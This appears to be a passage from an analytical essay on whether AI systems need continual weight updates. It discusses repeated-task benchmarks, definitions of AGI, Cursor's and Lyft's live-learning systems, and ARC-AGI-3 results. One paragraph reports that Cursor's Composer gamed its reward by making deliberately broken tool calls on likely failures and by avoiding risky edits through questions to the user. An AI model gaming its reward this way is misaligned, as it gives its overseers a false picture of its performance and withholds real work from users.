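Many continual tests go through the same tasks more than once. The longest sequences in *COOM* consist of eight tasks followed by the same eight again. Powers and colleagues go through their six Procgen games five times. If a test repeats its tasks for $M$ cycles, the share of training periods spent on a task the agent has already seen is

$$1-\frac{1}{M}$$

Repeats make up 50% of the test with two cycles and 80% with five. They bring back the overlap that a difficulty split is designed to remove, although here the earlier experience comes from the test itself.

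Suppose one agent averages 40% on its first visit to a task and 90% on later visits, while another averages 70% and 75%. Over five cycles, the first agent averages 80% and the second 74%. If every task were new, the first would average 40% and the second 70%. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that cycling through the tasks may favour methods such as CLEAR, which can store data from every task during the first cycle and replay it later.

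Repeating conditions helps measure whether an agent retains old skills and how quickly it relearns them. But a test of adaptation to new conditions needs a separate score for the agent's first visit to each one. Powers and colleagues calculate forgetting and transfer from the first cycle only, before any repeats, while their performance curves cover every cycle.

Repeats can also undo the benefit of limited tuning. In a sequence of five equal cycles, the first 20% of the lifetime contains every task. Mesbahi and colleagues' gridworld has a similar problem, because the rewards for some objects alternate between −1 and +2. They tuned on the first 20% so that the agent would see both versions once. Later swaps only brought back rewards that the designer had already seen.

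## Whether general intelligence requires continual weight updates

A better test could show how well an agent keeps learning. Whether an agent has to keep updating its weights to count as generally intelligent depends partly on the definition of general intelligence. It also depends on how much the agent can learn through its memory while its weights stay fixed.

### Three definitions

In his interview with Patel, Sutton adopted the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". He added that an intelligent agent receives a lifelong stream of sensations and rewards, and alters its actions to increase the rewards. A frozen chess program has some ability to achieve a goal, so McCarthy's definition doesn't require learning. Sutton's addition requires the agent to learn, but an agent can do this by using its memory, without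 updating its weights, as the *RL²* agents do.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as varied and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gives each 10% of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4, 2023 (%) | GPT-5, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
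| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning new information. In one test, the tester teaches the model a procedure for cleaning up data, gives it a week's worth of other experiences, and then asks it to clean up a similar dataset in a new session, without external tools such as internet search. A model with fixed weights that starts each session with an empty context cannot pass, however capable it is otherwise.

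The definition does not specify how the model should retain the procedure. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on set of weights that keeps updating, and they consider long contexts an inefficient workaround that fails when a task involves weeks of accumulated information. But a model that saved notes and reread them might pass, if the tester did not count the notes as an external tool. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition also leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

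An AI with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this total could mislead, because the system would have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) varies how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The general formula for such an average is

$$M_p=\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

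where $x_i$ is the share of full marks for ability $i$. With $p=1$, this is the ordinary average, 57% for GPT-5. With $p=0.5$ it is 49%, and as $p$ approaches 0 it falls to 0%, because one of the ten scores is zero. A person with severe amnesia could also score 0% by that last method, which suggests that it is too strict as a measure of general intelligence.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of AI reasoning, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition does not specify whether the new skill is stored in the weights or in memory.

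None of the three definitions explicitly requires weight updates. Updates are necessary only if memory cannot support enough learning, which is an empirical question.

### Systems that update while people use them

Behdin and colleagues present Cursor Tab and Lyft's matching system as successes for continual learning. Both systems learned from live use, but the companies' published results do not compare either system with a frozen copy.

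Cursor Tab suggests edits while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that it handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions users accept. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

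$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best to stay silent when the chance is below 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, assuming programmers typed as much as before. The benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. If users had previously accepted 40 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 40 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 60 to 39.

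This comparison cannot separate the effect of frequent updates from the effects of the new reward and the live data. Cursor also updated so often partly because its training algorithm requires data from the current version of the model, and each update makes the earlier data out of date. A company could train a model this way for a month and then freeze it. To measure the value of continuing to update the model, Cursor would have to keep a frozen copy in service and see how far it fell behind the updated one.

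Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, the updated version's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. This is better evidence than the comparison for Cursor Tab, but the paper does not give the age of the version used for comparison, so it is unclear how much a frozen model would lose over time.

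Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded any attempt in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor's staff corrected the reward in both cases, and they test each version before release. Behdin and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal, but people at Cursor had to keep repairing Composer's.

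Lyft's system matches drivers with passengers. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how it estimates what a driver in a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. It then favours trips that take drivers to places where they are likely to earn more. After a match, it corrects its estimate:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma^{d}\,V(s')-V(s)\big]$$

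Here $s$ is the driver's situation, $s'$ the situation at the destination, $r$ the fare, $d$ the length of the trip and $\alpha$ the step size. Suppose the estimate is \$100 in a suburb and \$110 downtown. Without discounting, a \$20 trip from the suburb to downtown suggests that the suburb is worth \$130. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the suburb rises to \$103.

In 2021, Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off in all its regions. Dividing users into two groups would have biased the result, because both groups shared the same drivers. With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, and cancellations by riders fell by 3%. Lyft estimated from its internal models that the system would bring in over \$30 million a year in extra revenue.

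This experiment compared the new system with a "myopic" algorithm that did not consider drivers' future earnings. The new system both looked ahead and updated its estimates in real time, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the two changes. In Kellogg Insight (2023), Sébastien Martin, who worked on the system, attributes the improvement to better use of drivers. Looking ahead could achieve some of that even with fixed estimates. Earlier systems elsewhere learned such estimates from past data and kept them fixed for up to a week. A comparison with one of those systems would have isolated the effect of continual updates.

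There is some evidence that the updates helped. In Miami on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, the estimates rose well above those of the week before, then came back down. Estimates fixed a week earlier would have been too low. But Azagirre and colleagues don't report how many extra rides the updates produced.

The result also provides little evidence about deep networks. Lyft's system adds up separate values for factors such as location and time of day. Lyft rejected deep learning for this purpose because it was not transparent enough. The system is in some ways closer to a constantly updated record of market conditions than to a network that acquires new skills.

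### Progress between releases

Jackson and colleagues call Cursor's approach unusual, because most other language model providers release a new version only every few months. Models released this infrequently have still improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

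This rise is strong evidence that a company can greatly extend what its agents can do by replacing old models with newly trained ones, but it does not show that any one agent improves with practice. An agent could complete 41% of projects and do no better on its fiftieth job for a client than on its first. The failures also don't establish whether agents need to keep learning after release, since an agent may fail a project because it lacks a skill that better training before release would have provided.

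AI models also solved well-known mathematical problems in 2026. In May, for example, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Sutton had already told Patel that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the physical world, because it involves working out the consequences of given assumptions. On that view, a model can find an important proof without being able to learn how an unfamiliar environment works.

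In the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said the field had no examples of systems that learned a model of their world and then planned with it. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that used abstractions they had discovered themselves.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's third test, ARC-AGI-3, requires both learning and planning. Each game takes place on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to work out what the actions do and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. According to *Schema* (2026), ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official tests and 55 private games for competitions.

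On each level, the score compares the agent's number of actions with the median among first-time players who completed it. The penalty for using more actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes 40 actions where the median is 20 earns about $(20/40)^2$, or a quarter of the credit for that level.

Scores rose very quickly during 2026. The figures for May come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*:

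| Date | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00 |

The rise in scores from one model to the next reflects progress between releases. But a high score also requires learning during the test, because the model has to discover each game's rules as it plays.

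ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two kinds of memory for the same model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. In the other, the software also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The comparison covers six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only (%) | Preserved reasoning (%) |
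|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Better memory raised the score by 36 to 81 points. A different form of memory was enough for the model to master the games, though someone who saw only the results with notes might have concluded that it needed weight updates. ARC Prize does not state whether the weights stayed fixed, but neither setup, as described, includes any training during a game.

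With preserved reasoning and maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it made up as it played. In a third setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze game with guards. It then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened.

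This looks like learning a model of an unfamiliar world and planning with it, which counts against Sutton's claim that there are no examples. The invented notation is also some evidence against Javed's narrower version of the claim. The programs weaken Patel's saxophone analogy too, because a saved program can carry out a procedure that written advice would only describe. But solving a maze with a program is very different from physically playing an instrument.

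Memory settings also complicate comparisons between models. The Decoder describes a dispute in which OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol could beat Claude Opus 5 with a newer interface and two extra settings. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings available to every user, but not software built specifically for the test. ARC Prize's list of results does not show which setup produced each score, so some of the rise during 2026 may come from better memory software. Better software cannot easily explain the whole rise, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone.

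The models may also have trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, whose puzzles store colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code. If companies trained their models on many games like the 25 public ones, the overlap between training and test could be larger than it appears. The high scores would then support Amodei's view that broad training and learning in context are enough for a wide range of tasks, but they would be weaker evidence that a model can learn skills far from its training.

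The games are also short. A person can finish one in about 20 minutes, and the rules never change. ARC Prize says GPT-6 Astra's result is not proof of AGI and the games do not represent the complexity of the real world. A model could master all of them and still be unable to build up a skill over several weeks.

### Comparing weight updates with memory

The two earlier ARC tests, which consist of separate puzzles, allow an indirect comparison. In test-time training, a model trains briefly on the few examples in a puzzle before answering it, so its weights change during the test. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this method reached 53.5% on the first test in a 2024 competition. In 2025, a team from Nvidia combined it with artificial training data and won the competition on the second test with a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 24%.

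By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second. It probably does not retrain itself on each puzzle. If that is right, changing the weights during the test was one way to make progress but not a necessary one. However, the comparison is far from even, because the models differ greatly in size and training, and the competitions used different puzzles from those in ARC Prize's list.

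A fair experiment would give four copies of one model the same job for several weeks, with the same experience and computing budget. Suppose they had these success rates at the end:

| | Fixed weights (%) | Updated weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory between tasks | 40 | 65 |
| Memory between tasks | 70 | 72 |

Weight updates add 25 points without memory but only 2 points with it. The comparison between the two copies with memory matters most for this dispute. A researcher who compared only the two without memory would greatly overestimate the need for updates.

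Those who favour frozen weights expect that difference to stay small as the job goes on, or to shrink as memory improves. Sutton and Javed expect it to grow, especially if the job requires a skill unlike anything in training or if a basic skill stops working, as when a person loses the sense of their body's position. The job should therefore include both kinds of challenge as well as variations on familiar tasks. The experimenters would also have to retest old skills, because updates that teach a new skill can damage others.

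If updates provided a large benefit, the experiment would need a fifth copy, with memory and monthly retraining. Continual updates would be necessary only if that copy also fell well short.
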